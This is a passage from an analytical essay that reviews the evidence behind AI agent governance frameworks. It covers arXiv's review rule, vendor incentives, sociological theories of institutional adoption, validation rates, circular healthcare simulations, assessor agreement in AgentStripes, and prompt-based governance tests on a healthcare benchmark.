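
arXiv turned out to be right about the rates. For 2025, Alpha's corrected estimates were 28.2% of computer science reviews and 18.9% of other papers, and Pangram's were 43.3% and 23.3%. But there are far more of the other papers, about 142,000 in 2025 against 12,000 reviews. Scaling up Pangram's results, Elazar and Antoniak estimated 4,783 AI-written reviews and 26,801 AI-written papers of other kinds, almost six times as many. With Alpha the ratio is nearly eight. They conclude that a rule against reviews makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

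These estimates come from titles and abstracts, and people often use a model to polish an abstract they could have written themselves. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them. The objection still holds, because the full-text rates for 2025 were 26% for reviews and 16% for other papers, which would still mean about seven AI-written papers of other kinds for every AI-written review.

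The argument about moderators' time is weaker. Elazar and Antoniak could study only the papers that arXiv had posted, because their requests for submission data failed. If moderators were already turning away many AI-written reviews, reviews were taking up more of their time than the posted papers suggest.

The rule affects some subjects much more than others. In Computers and Society, the category that covers computing ethics, law and policy, 49.2% of papers were reviews and 20.2% were AI-written, the highest shares among the ten categories in the study. These figures don't show how many of the reviews were AI-written. In computer vision, only 2.4% of papers were reviews. Elazar and Antoniak warn that the rule could remove about half of the papers in Computers and Society. That is an upper limit, because authors can still post a review after it passes peer review.

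Across the ten categories, the reported correlation between the share of reviews and the share of AI-written papers is 0.886. The figure is correct based on the paper's table, which gives both shares for every category. But it depends heavily on Computers and Society, and without that category the correlation is about 0.65.

### Whether a framework paper escapes the rule

Adding a framework can probably keep a paper from being classed as a review. Elazar and Antoniak instructed their classifier not to count papers "presenting new methods" as reviews. They don't know exactly how arXiv's moderators decide, so this is an approximation. By that standard, an author who only summarises 130 studies has written a review, but adding a new framework gives the author a fair claim to original research.

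A contact at arXiv reportedly said that the initial filter considers only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator makes the final decision on anything it flags. *The Moral Check* mentions its review in the abstract but not in the title, and the abstract gives more space to the framework. Both this paper and Shariff's appeared after the rule took effect. They show that frameworks can get onto arXiv, but two papers are too few to show how often moderators accept them.

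The rule may even encourage new frameworks, because someone with a finished literature review and no journal acceptance now has a reason to turn the review into one by adding pillars and a score. Nobody seems to have measured whether authors have done this.

arXiv has since added a limit on everyone. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that submissions had doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and called the new limit a stopgap. Avasthi (2026) gives the terms: two submissions per person per calendar month, with rejected ones included in the count, and no more than three active at once. Avasthi objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science gets onto the record, and Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, describes a wider debate about the cap. For governance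 frameworks it will probably make little difference. One person can still post 24 papers a year, and the supply comes from many people who each write one or two.

### What sellers gain

For a consultancy or vendor, a published framework is advertising. It defines a problem that the publisher sells help with. A maturity model is particularly useful for this, because almost every customer will score below the top level and want to know how to move up.

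Shariff's paper shows how this can work in practice. It has a section on shareholder value, which describes the pilot as the size of "a focused diagnostic engagement" that a company could fund. A company that ran the pilot would obtain a DNA-Coefficient and reach level 3 of the maturity model. The paper therefore supplies the problem, the measure and a service that produces the measure. (Shariff does acknowledge a conflict of interest, though a different one: the framework would limit the power of the kind of technology executive that Shariff has a professional interest in becoming.)

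Larger sellers have similar arrangements. Eticas publishes its taxonomy and also sells audits, and Mindgard sells the kind of adversarial testing that AIUC-1 certification includes. Their documents can still be sound, since people who assess systems for a living know things that academics don't, and customers can reasonably expect them to write some of it down. But customers usually buy before anyone could know whether the framework reduces incidents, so the seller earns little extra by finding out.

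AIUC may be an exception because it insures agents as well as publishing a standard for them. An insurer loses money when a certified agent causes damage, so AIUC has a better reason than most publishers to find out which controls work, provided it has enough claims to learn from.

Drafting now takes less effort for sellers too. Shariff discloses using Claude for literature searches, drafting suggestions and editing, and Amin and colleagues disclose using AI tools to edit their language. Neither disclosure is a sign of bad work, but using AI to write can lead to less checking. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The revised version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. The report was an assurance review of a welfare compliance system,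 not a framework for agents, but both are long, expert-sounding documents about whether an organisation's controls are sound.

### Why organisations want one

A board that approves the use of agents will eventually have to explain how the company controls them. "We follow this framework" is a short answer that outsiders recognise. Developing controls from scratch would take longer and might look worse, even if they were better.

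Amin and colleagues describe certification under standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 as legally voluntary but commercially required. A supplier that needs a certificate to win a contract benefits as soon as it gets one, whether or not its agents make fewer mistakes afterwards. A checklist also gives insurers at least some way to compare applicants when they have to set prices without much claims history.

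Some laws reward companies more directly for following a framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk-management framework. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, offered a similar defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. Lawmakers later postponed the act from February to June 2026 amid calls to rewrite it, so the current statute may differ.

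Both provisions, as enacted, credit a company for following a recognised framework, and neither requires evidence that the framework reduces harm. This mainly helps established documents such as NIST's. A new framework for agents gets no automatic credit, which may be one reason so many authors include a crosswalk to NIST. With a crosswalk, a customer can at least tell its lawyers that the new framework covers the old one.

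### Three explanations from sociology

Long before AI agents existed, sociologists were studying how practices can spread without evidence that they work. Three well-known explanations lead to different predictions about agent governance.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations have many departments, policies and procedures that seem unrelated to their daily work because outsiders expect them. Having them makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings it money, staff and protection from criticism. Since the procedures often get in the way of the work, people keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also argued that such organisations avoid close inspection because it would expose the separation, and gave the example of a hospital that counts the patients it treats rather than those it cures.

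If this account is right, companies will adopt agent frameworks when regulators, customers or competitors expect it, rather than after an incident of their own. What staff do with agents will differ from what the policy describes, and companies will be reluctant to let anyone measure results. Shariff's DNA-Coefficient is in effect a proposed measure of decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, so by this account the companies with the most to learn from it would be the least willing to calculate it.

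Eric Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996) is more about the sellers. Consultants, business schools, gurus and the business press compete to launch techniques that managers will see as both rational and new. A technique becomes a fashion when enough people believe, for a while, that it represents progress. Abrahamson and Gregory Fairchild later traced the fashion for quality circles, small groups of workers who met to solve production problems. The number of articles about them rose steeply in the early 1980s and then collapsed. Articles published during the rise were more enthusiastic and less reasoned than those published during the decline.

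For agents, this predicts that many similar frameworks will appear under different names, and that interest will peak and then move to a new label before anyone has settled whether the old ones worked. It also predicts that most of the critical evaluation will arrive late, when the frameworks are already going out of fashion.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors can rarely inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect its system for controlling the work. Organisations respond by producing whatever an auditor can check. Sometimes this paperwork stays separate from the real work, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, but sometimes people start to do the job in whatever way leaves the best record. When an audit misses a disaster, people usually ask for more auditing.

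Power's account predicts frameworks full of logs, named owners and signatures. *The Moral Check* fits well because it requires five documents and three sign-offs before release. But one paper is weak support for a theory, and a good safety system would need records too.

The three accounts are easiest to tell apart after a serious accident at a company that followed a respected framework. Meyer and Rowan would expect the company to keep the framework and work much as before. Abrahamson would expect it to switch to a newer one, and Power would expect it to hire more auditors. A more charitable explanation for the present rush is that agents are new, people need advice now, and somebody has to write the first version before anyone can test it. If that is right, we should expect testing to catch up as the frameworks get older, and authors to drop the parts that fail.

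## How often frameworks are validated, and by what kind of test

No figure seems to exist for how many agent governance frameworks have any validation. The nearest substitutes are reviews of earlier AI governance tools. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of validation in 226 responsible AI tools and found them in 82 (36.3%). This number is easy to misuse because it covers tools rather than frameworks, and a made-up example was enough to qualify.

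### What the 36% figure counts

The team searched Google Scholar and Scopus for phrases such as "AI governance" and "responsible AI auditing", then repeated the searches with "machine learning" in place of "AI". They kept the top 100 results for each phrase and removed duplicates, which left 1,313 papers. Many of these were irrelevant, such as papers about using AI to audit company accounts. Removing them left 416 papers, which the team narrowed to 226 tools using inclusion criteria.

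Kuehnert and colleagues included a tool only if it offered something concrete, such as code, a questionnaire or a detailed guide, and it was clear who should use it or at what stage. They excluded purely conceptual papers and general advice such as "organizations should consider fairness". They define frameworks as abstract guidance on what to do and why, and tools as the means of doing it, and they study only the tools. Many agent governance frameworks would probably be excluded under these criteria. Since abstract documents are also harder to test than software, the validation rate for frameworks may well be below the 36% found for tools, but the study has no data on that.

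The category of validated tools isn't perfectly clear-cut. Its examples include Singapore's general Model AI Governance Framework, the forerunner of the country's 2026 framework for agents, and a literature review that the team had used to find other tools.

A tool counted as validated if its documentation included a hypothetical case study, an experiment, a pilot or a report of real use. Kuehnert and colleagues don't break down the 82 by type of validation, so readers can't tell how many of them any organisation had tried. They acknowledge that many of the validations took place far from real working conditions.

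The reliability of the 36% is also unknown, because the researchers report no agreement score for whether a tool was validated. Two of them independently labelled a small subset of the tools, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was good for the stage of development a tool addresses (0.883) and the role it is meant for (0.824).

The paper gives the number of unvalidated tools as 151 of 226, or 63.7%. The 151 is almost certainly a misprint for 144, which is both 226 minus 82 and 63.7% of 226.

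"Unvalidated" here means only that the tool's own documentation mentions no validation. Other researchers may have tested the tool later. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that busy organisations rarely look for such studies, which is plausible, though they didn't test this.

The label "validated" can also mislead. A model card is a short standard document that describes an AI model's purpose, performance and limits. Model cards count as validated because their inventors illustrated the idea with two hypothetical cases. Later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms, some of which matter more to the communities a model affects, even though the inventors wanted the cards to serve those communities. The hypothetical cases were unlikely to reveal this problem because nobody had to use a card to make a decision.

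The validated tools are also mostly for people who build AI. Of the 82 tools, 78.0% address developers' work and only 18.3% address the work of an organisation's leaders. By contrast, much of the advice in agent governance frameworks is for managers deciding whether to deploy an agent and who will be accountable for it.

### Sorting the tests by type

A review from the previous year covers a narrower field but has the breakdown that the 36% figure lacks. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, examined 37 proposed frameworks for documenting datasets, models and AI systems, including model cards. They sorted each one by how anyone had evaluated it when it was published:

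| Type of evaluation | What it involves | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| None | No evaluation | 4 |
| Feasibility analysis | Someone, often the author, fills in the documentation for a real or hypothetical system | 26 |
| Practitioner lab study | People who work with AI try the framework in a controlled setting | 6 |
| Practitioner real-world study | Researchers examine its use in people's actual jobs | 1 |

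(The counts come from the review's list of publications. Its text mentions eight frameworks with empirical evidence, one more than the list supports.)

A validation rate means little without its definition of validation. Kuehnert and colleagues accepted a hypothetical case as validation, and by that standard 33 of the 37 frameworks (89%) were validated. If the test must involve practitioners, seven (19%) were.

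The two reviews disagree about how to classify *Datasheets for Datasets*, a well-known questionnaire about how a dataset was made. Kuehnert and colleagues cite it as an example of a real-world pilot. Winecoff and Bogen list it as a feasibility analysis, possibly because they ignored contact with practitioners if a framework's authors mentioned it only briefly.

Both reviews are now dated, and neither covers agents. But the documentation review also covers what happened after the frameworks came out. In it, Winecoff and Bogen found 14 further studies that evaluated documentation without proposing a new framework. Six took place in workplaces, five took place in labs, and three examined only published documents.

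These studies found problems that a feasibility analysis would probably miss, because an author who demonstrates a new form has time to fill it in properly and wants it to succeed. Practitioners with deadlines copied text from the documentation of other systems or left questions blank. Fewer than 30% of public model cards contained any evaluation results. In one lab study, people with documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, but both they and people without it struggled to turn concerns into a plan.

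Twelve of the 14 studies date from 2021 or later, at least two years after model cards appeared. This gives some support to the charitable view that frameworks have to be written before anyone can test them. On the same schedule, most comparable studies of 2025's agent frameworks would appear in 2027 or later. However, Winecoff and Bogen chose the studies for relevance, so the sample isn't systematic. Even with these studies, they describe the evidence that documentation improves governance outcomes as limited.

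Part of the reason is that studies of practitioners often examine usability (whether people find a tool easy to adopt) rather than effectiveness (whether using it produces the promised benefit). *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) proposed a framework for evaluating effectiveness, with guidance on keeping such evaluations valid. Kuehnert and colleagues endorsed the idea a year later, but found that most of the tools they reviewed still had no evidence of usability or effectiveness.

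### Unsound measures in official tools

A framework can also recommend a bad method. In *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed 18 AI governance tools in detail, focusing on those that governments and international bodies publish or promote. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned or recommended at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised.

One is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US guidelines on hiring. It compares the rates at which an employer selects people from two groups:

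$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the less-selected group}}{\text{selection rate of the more-selected group}}$$

If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination and deserves a closer look. This is a rough screen for hiring in the US, but software developers have turned it into a general test of whether an AI system is fair. Even within hiring it has limits. The chair of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law called it "worrisome" when employers treat a passing ratio as proof that they have no problem.

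The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate which inputs most influenced a model's output. Tim Miller, a professor of AI at the University of Queensland, told Kaye and Dixon that LIME is unstable and that methods based on SHAP have limited effectiveness.

The publishers included government bodies. SHAP or LIME appeared in Chile's procurement form for government algorithms, in a fairness methodology from Singapore's central bank and in AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. At least 12 entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools also used one of the criticised measures.

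The 39% is seven of 18 hand-picked tools, so it is not an estimate for the whole field. A tool can mention a measure without relying on it, and each of the three measures can be reasonable in the right setting. The count dates from 2023 and nobody seems to have repeated it, so it is weak evidence of what these publishers recommend now. It does show that official publication did not guarantee that anyone had checked the methods.

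### The evidence behind models for agents

For agents, the best overview is the classification that Naik and colleagues published in October 2026 alongside their own maturity model, AgentStripes. For several of the items they list, they note what evidence exists:

- AGENTSAFE, a governance framework, has a plan for validation.
- AI-ZTMM, the maturity model for an organisation's control over its agents, has had a review by experts. Its developers also checked its coverage against recorded attacks on AI systems. No organisation has applied it yet.
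- The Agent Maturity Compass, an open-source tool that grades individual agents, has no published validation.
- Acharya's governance maturity model has been through a simulation and nothing else.
- An interview study placed 12 real companies on a six-level scale of agent adoption.

The strongest result in the overview is for CLEAR, which evaluates agents rather than the organisations that run them. It combines cost, speed, accuracy, reliability and compliance into one score. Fifteen people who lead agent deployments at companies rated how ready some agents were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the CLEAR score, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This is decent evidence that the score captures what experts look for, but it doesn't show whether the experts were right about the agents.

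Plans for validation are common. *EEFA* (2026), an ethical evaluation framework for agents, draws on 67 papers and an audit of twelve agent benchmarks. It includes a protocol for testing the framework on three systems, including AutoGPT and Claude Computer Use, but leaves the testing to future work. The protocol is more useful than a vague promise because other people can run it, but it doesn't yet show whether the framework works.

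Some authors test their own software instead. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes a way to record which prompts, models, tools and policies make up an agent system, so that a company can trace the effects of a change. The paper proves that this tracing always ends and gives a single answer, and a working program applies the method to agents built with three popular software kits. This is more rigorous than most framework papers. But Quessadda-Vial, who works at the consultancy PwC, wrote the model, the program and the scenarios. The results also concern whether the records stay consistent, so they can't show whether a company will have fewer accidents.

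Peer review doesn't show that a framework works either. Raji and Bashir class several of their 21 peer-reviewed papers as conceptual or theoretical. Reviewers can judge whether an argument makes sense, but they don't normally try out the framework.

### Whether assessors would agree on a level

Naik and colleagues examined maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found no reported data for any of them on how well auditors agree about which level to assign. This is surprising, because agreement is fairly easy to measure. A customer learns nothing from a certificate if one auditor puts the company at level 2 and another puts it at level 4.

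AgentStripes gives a single released version of an agent between zero and seven stripes. Assessors rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether the agent's runs have a limit and whether consequential actions wait for approval. The weighted score determines the number of stripes, but certain weaknesses cap it. An agent rated below 2 on any of the main safety capabilities can't get more than one stripe, however well it does elsewhere. Anything above two stripes requires evidence from actual runs.

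The trial covered 30 public code repositories and used only their code and documentation, so two stripes was the highest possible result. Three AI judges, all versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, rated each repository from a dossier of up to 90,000 characters. The judges were supposed to abstain if the answer might be in a file outside the dossier. Seventeen repositories got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 had no definite level, because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files.

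Naik and colleagues then compared the results of different panels of judges:

| | Same dossier | Dossier usually different |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories compared | 30 | 22 |
| Agreement on individual ratings (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Repositories with the same level | 27 | 11 |
| Agreement on levels (Cohen's kappa) | 0.79 | 0.09 |

Nearly every repository was at zero or one stripe, so two panels would often match by luck. Matching on 11 of 22 gave a kappa of 0.09, which is about what chance would produce.

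The individual ratings still agreed well in both comparisons because alpha covers only the capabilities that both panels rated. If only one dossier includes the file that limits an agent's runs, the panel reading that dossier rates the capability and the other abstains, so alpha excludes it. But the abstention leaves the safety requirement undecided, and AgentStripes then reports the lowest level the agent might have. A few missing files can therefore change the level while agreement on the ratings remains excellent.

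Human auditors could have the same problem if each asked a company for different documents, though this trial didn't include human auditors. A framework that reports agreement between assessors should therefore also report whether they gathered their own evidence.

The judges' agreement is a sign of consistency rather than accuracy, because they belonged to one family of models, worked from one prompt and probably share blind spots. Naik and colleagues also changed the rules after seeing results. Under the earlier rules, no repository was at zero stripes, 26 were at one and four were at two. Under the final rules, nine were at zero, 20 at one and one at two, counting undecided cases at their lowest possible level. The team chose the main safety threshold of 2 by judgement, and lowering it to 1 would change the level of 13 repositories.

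All five authors work at Algen.AI, an AI company in Bengaluru, so they had some reason to present their model favourably, but they published a kappa of 0.09 and called the levels unvalidated. They have also proposed a study in which at least two human experts would assess each agent and researchers would test whether agents held back by the safety requirement commit more violations under attack. They write that until someone runs this study, any claim that more stripes mean fewer failures is unsupported.

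### Circular validation in a healthcare simulation

Simulation is an attractive way to validate a framework because it needs no auditors, customers or accidents. It can also be circular, producing a result that the authors had already built into the assumptions.

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), for example, propose a framework called UALM in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, first posted in January and revised in May. UALM has five layers: a registry of agents, coordination between agents, limits on memory and patient data, live guardrails, and management of each agent until its retirement. No hospital had used it, so they simulated three imaginary ones over six months. They ran each hospital 1,000 times under each of four conditions: no governance, a registry only, UALM, and "NIST RMF-Lite", their simplified version of NIST's general framework.

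Every month, the program injected seven kinds of failure at random:

| Failure | Base chance per agent per month | UALM layer that handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drifts outside its approved role | 8% | Guardrails |
| Agent sees more patient data than it needs | 6% | Memory and data |
| Agent's owner leaves and nobody takes over | 5% | Registry |
| New agent duplicates an existing one | 4% | Registry |
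| Someone attacks the agent with malicious input | 4% | Guardrails |
| Two agents give conflicting clinical outputs | 3% | Coordination |
| Vendor stops supporting the agent | 2% | Retirement |

Prakash and colleagues explain that the percentages are assumptions because no suitable data exist. The last column matters more, because it lists UALM as addressing all seven kinds of failure, but they had picked failures that each match one of its layers. The list doesn't include a doctor approving an agent's wrong summary without reading it, so the test doesn't cover that failure.

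They also chose how well each form of governance would detect failures. With no governance, the detection rate is zero. A registry detects 85% of duplicates and 70% of ownerless agents but little else. NIST RMF-Lite detects 25% to 50% of each kind of failure, and UALM detects 78% to 92%. To allow for a gradual start, UALM works at 50% of full strength in the first month and reaches 97% in the sixth, with an average of about 78%.

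The paper then reports that UALM detected between 62% and 74% of failures, depending on the kind. Anyone can get almost the same answer by multiplying the assumptions:

$$0.78 \times 0.78 \approx 0.61 \qquad\qquad 0.78 \times 0.92 \approx 0.72$$

The simulated figures are slightly higher, probably because the hospitals keep adding agents and so have more failures in the later months, when UALM is at its strongest.

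The maturity levels are circular in a less obvious way. UALM has a four-level maturity model, and a hospital reaches Level 2 only if it meets seven thresholds at once. The table compares those thresholds with the average results for the medium-sized hospital in month six.

| Measure | Needed for Level 2 | UALM | NIST RMF-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | at least 80% | 89.4% | 76.5% |
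| Time to revoke a retired agent's credentials | at most 14 days | 3.1 days | 15.5 days |
| Tool calls logged | at least 60% | 86.5% | 54.9% |
| Agents without an owner | at most 10% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Workflows limited to necessary patient data | at least 60% | 71.7% | 40.5% |
| Agents outside their approved settings | at most 15% | 14.6% | 27.3% |
| Incidents per agent per month | at most 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

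On average, NIST RMF-Lite misses all seven thresholds, while UALM meets six and narrowly misses the other. With UALM, the small hospital reached Level 2 in 18.5% of runs, the medium one in 19.5% and the large one in 21.1%. None of them reached it in any run with a registry or NIST RMF-Lite.

Prakash and colleagues explain that the rivals "structurally fail" on particular measures. A registry alone fails on revoking credentials and on logging, and NIST RMF-Lite fails on patient data and drift. This is accurate, but the result carries little weight because the researchers made the rivals weak on certain measures, set thresholds the rivals could not reach, and required a hospital to meet every threshold. They then took the rivals' zeros as a sign of "strong discriminant validity", meaning that the maturity model can tell good governance from bad. The test shows this only for four conditions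 that they had programmed to be different, and real hospitals might not differ so clearly.

The thresholds also have little support. The paper lists a source for each one, but two of those sources are "Simulation parameter" and "Assumption".

The statistical tests don't strengthen the argument. All 105 comparisons were significant at p < 0.001, but a p-value only helps to rule out chance as the cause of a difference. Here the researchers already knew the cause because they had written it into the program, and with enough runs even a tiny programmed difference would become significant. They sensibly emphasized effect sizes more, but those also come from the assumptions in the program.

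The comparison with NIST may do the most harm if people quote it. NIST's framework doesn't specify a detection rate, and a hospital that followed it carefully might revoke credentials the same day. In their methods section, Prakash and colleagues correctly call the results "model-based projections rather than observed performance". In the discussion, they wrongly describe the same simulation as an empirical evaluation that quantifies a gap in existing standards.

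Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, have a simpler model with the same weakness. It deals with employees who use personal AI accounts for work, not with agents. One of its measures is the gap between what existing frameworks cover on paper and what a company can enforce on accounts it doesn't own. The gap shrinks as the company adds technical controls from a list of seven:

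$$\text{gap} = \text{starting gap} \times \left(1 - 0.90 \times \frac{\text{controls in use}}{7}\right)$$

At level 1, the company bans personal accounts but uses none of the seven controls, so the gap doesn't shrink. At level 5, it uses all seven, and the gap falls by exactly 90%. Bello and Hastings conclude that bans achieve little and layers of controls a lot. They reasonably left policy and training out of the calculation because they couldn't justify numbers for them, but a ban is a policy, so the calculation could not show it reducing the gap. They do call the model directional rather than empirical, and leave testing to future work.

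### What a simulation can still establish

A simulation shows what follows from a set of assumptions, which is sometimes useful. In the healthcare study, about four in five UALM runs failed to reach Level 2 within six months, even though the assumptions favoured UALM. If Prakash and colleagues' other assumptions are roughly right, a hospital that promises its board Level 2 in that time will probably miss the target.

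A simulation can also reveal which assumptions matter most. When the adoption of UALM stalled partway, the medium-sized hospital had 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111. Prakash and colleagues say that this wiped out about 80% of the benefit, but their own numbers suggest a smaller loss. They report that UALM normally cuts incidents by 60%, so the rate without governance must be about 0.28:

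$$\frac{0.186 - 0.111}{0.28 - 0.111} \approx 0.44$$

Stalling therefore removes a little under half of the benefit. That is still a large enough loss to justify measuring how quickly real hospitals adopt such controls.

Some results can surprise the people who wrote the program. Prakash and colleagues tested whether a rise in drifting or ownerless agents predicted more incidents a month later. The correlation was about 0.6 for the medium-sized hospital but about −0.5 for the large one. They concluded that the warning signs would need adjusting for the number of agents.

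The UALM paper's sensitivity tests changed the failure rates, the growth in agents and the speed of UALM's adoption, but not the rivals' detection rates, although the abstract lists detection rates among the assumptions tested. The most useful run, which the paper doesn't report, would have raised the detection rate for NIST RMF-Lite until UALM lost its lead. Someone could then check whether hospitals that follow NIST's framework detect more failures than that break-even rate. The May text also still contains what looks like a drafting note, "Prior to final submission, convergence should be confirmed".

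### Where each study sits on the ladder

The table below places these studies on the six-rung ladder of evidence, which runs from internal consistency to a comparison of outcomes. Lab studies with practitioners don't match any rung exactly, but they are closest to expert review because outsiders try the framework without depending on it in their jobs.

| Study | What it offers as evidence | Rung |
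|---|---|---|
| *EEFA* | A test protocol that nobody has run | None yet |
| Quessadda-Vial | Proofs, working software and the author's own scenarios | 1 and 2 |
| Bello and Hastings | A formula with assumed effects | 2 |
| Prakash and colleagues | A simulation with assumed failures and detection rates | 2 |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | A count of 82 validated tools out of 226 | Mixed, from 1 upwards |
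| Winecoff and Bogen | A review of 37 frameworks | 26 at 2, six at 3, one at 5, four with none |
| Kaye and Dixon | Outside criticism of 18 tools | 3 |
| Naik and colleagues | Repeated assessments by AI judges | 4 in part, with no human assessors |
| *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* | Records from a deployed clinical agent | 5 |
| *When Agent Governance Helps* | A comparison of agents' task success | 6, for task results |

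The clinical study is the only one in the table that describes a governance framework for an agent in daily use. Governance of deployed clinical AI has received plenty of theoretical attention, but real implementations "remain rare", according to the study. The research team graded the agent's output against a rubric, passed the problems to engineers, and measured the effects of the fixes in controlled experiments. This is good evidence that a hospital can keep up such a routine. However, the experiments tested particular fixes, and a hospital without the framework might have made some of the same ones.

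## What outcome tests of governance measures have found

Michael Ray Johnson and Linda Naimi of Purdue University have come closest to testing the outcomes of a whole agent governance framework. They tested their own framework, trying 8 of its 26 components fully and another 4 in part. Most other comparisons deal with a single control, such as a written rule or an automatic check.

### A framework reduced to a prompt

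*When Agent Governance Helps*, published in September 2026, tests part of a framework that Johnson and Naimi built from 321 sources. The framework describes how to run a software product organisation made up of AI agents that set some of their own goals. Johnson and Naimi condensed its working routine and its list of forbidden decisions into about 5,200 characters of instructions and placed these before each task. They kept the model, tools and grader the same in each comparison. The test left out human approval, rules enforced by software and the log of evidence, although these are what many readers would think of as governance.

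The tasks came from CHI-Bench, another team's benchmark of healthcare administration, a field quite different from software development. The agent works in a simulator with 20 healthcare apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The benchmark has 25 tasks in each of three areas: prior authorisation (asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance), utilisation management (the insurer's side of such decisions) and care management (contacting patients and planning their continuing care).

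A grader checks the records that the agent leaves behind. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1, depending on how many of the weighted checks it passes. The stricter measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks fully solved in a single attempt:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{\text{tasks that pass every required check on the first attempt}}{\text{tasks attempted}}$$

An agent that always gets nine checks out of ten right can have a high average score and a pass@1 of zero.

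The table shows how adding the procedure affected five of the more capable models. Percentages are pass@1 without and with the procedure, and the other entries are changes in the average score.

| Model | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% to 40% | 8% to 16% | No matched comparison on all 25 tasks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% to 32% | Score fell by 0.248 | Not available |
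| Kimi 2.7-code | 12% to 32% | Score fell by 0.021 | Score fell by 0.188 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28% to 28% | 20% to 32% | 25% to 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% to 16% | Not reported | Not reported |

The gain in prior authorisation is probably real for some models, since three of the five improved by a similar amount, but it's less certain than the paper suggests. With both Gemini and Kimi, the procedure turned five failures into successes and no successes into failures. Johnson and Naimi report a p-value of about 0.03 for this result, using a one-sided test, which considers only the chance of an improvement. Their other results show that the procedure can also do harm, so a two-sided test is more appropriate, and it gives 0.0625 for each model.

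The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In care management with GPT-5.6-sol, the number of fully solved tasks fell from six to two out of 24, while the average score rose by 0.007.

On a weaker model, Qwen3.6, the full procedure did worse than no procedure. Johnson and Naimi tried four versions on 20 tasks:

| Instructions added | Average score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 2 of 20 |
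| Full procedure, about 5,200 characters | 0.393 | 1 of 20 |
| Short version, about 1,200 characters | 0.478 | 2 of 20 |
| One sentence telling the agent to verify its writes | 0.590 | 4 of 20 |

The single sentence was an instruction to reread every record the agent had written and confirm that the change had been saved. It addressed the open models' common failure to check an action before moving on. The doubling of task success reported in the paper's summary consists of two extra tasks, and a paired test gave a p-value of about 0.75. The harm from the full procedure is just as uncertain. In prior authorisation, the score on one task fell from 1.00 to 0.10. The pooled averages imply 12 prior authorisation tasks, so this one accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in that area.

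Johnson and Naimi hypothesise that a long procedure competes with the task for a model's attention, so it helps only models with capacity to spare. That would explain why the short version did better than the full one on Qwen3.6. It explains the strongest models' results less well, because GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 gained nothing in prior authorisation. Johnson and Naimi propose testing the idea by varying model size and effort directly. Until somebody does this, it's too easy to explain any disappointing result by saying that the model had no spare capacity for that task.

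The wording of the procedure also caused trouble. In some cases, a tool recommended submitting a request even though the file contained a reason not to. One model always overrode the tool in these cases, and another always followed it. Johnson and Naimi noticed that their procedure told the agent to "drive the case to its correct terminal status", which may have encouraged it to submit. Telling the agent it could override the tool changed nothing. When they rewrote the paragraph so that refusing, escalating and gathering more information also counted as complete outcomes, one of the most persistent failures became a full success. They added the new wording to the standard procedure partway through the study, and haven't checked whether it makes agents refuse too many valid requests.

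### Task-specific instructions

The largest gain came from adding a description of what the finished work should contain for each case, based on the case's own policy and published standards. With Opus 4.8, pass@1 in prior authorisation rose to 68%. The paper also reports 84%, but that is when the system can choose from five attempts.

Some of this improvement may come from learning how the benchmark awards marks. Johnson and Naimi refined the descriptions by looking at failures on the same 25 tasks. They found, for example, that the grader required the billing codes written in the patient's chart, even where a professional coder might prefer others. Copying the chart could be good practice in a clinic too, but the test can't show whether the improvement reflects better practice or a better fit to the grader.

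They tried to address this by freezing the text and rerunning the tasks with and without the case-specific facts. Without the facts, the agent still solved 48%, twice the 24% it solved with no governance text. They conclude that most of the gain came from general governance. But they reran the same 25 tasks, so the general instructions may also have been fitted to those tasks. Their statistical argument is also weak, because it relies on the plausible range for the 48% starting at 30%, above 24%, and ignores that the 24% has its own range, from 12% to 43%.

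Johnson and Naimi call all their findings exploratory. Each comparison used between 5 and 25 tasks per area, nearly always with one run per task, and two of the five borderline tasks they reran gave a different result. The benchmark measures only whether paperwork is correct and complete, so even a large and certain gain would be evidence about task success rather than safety.

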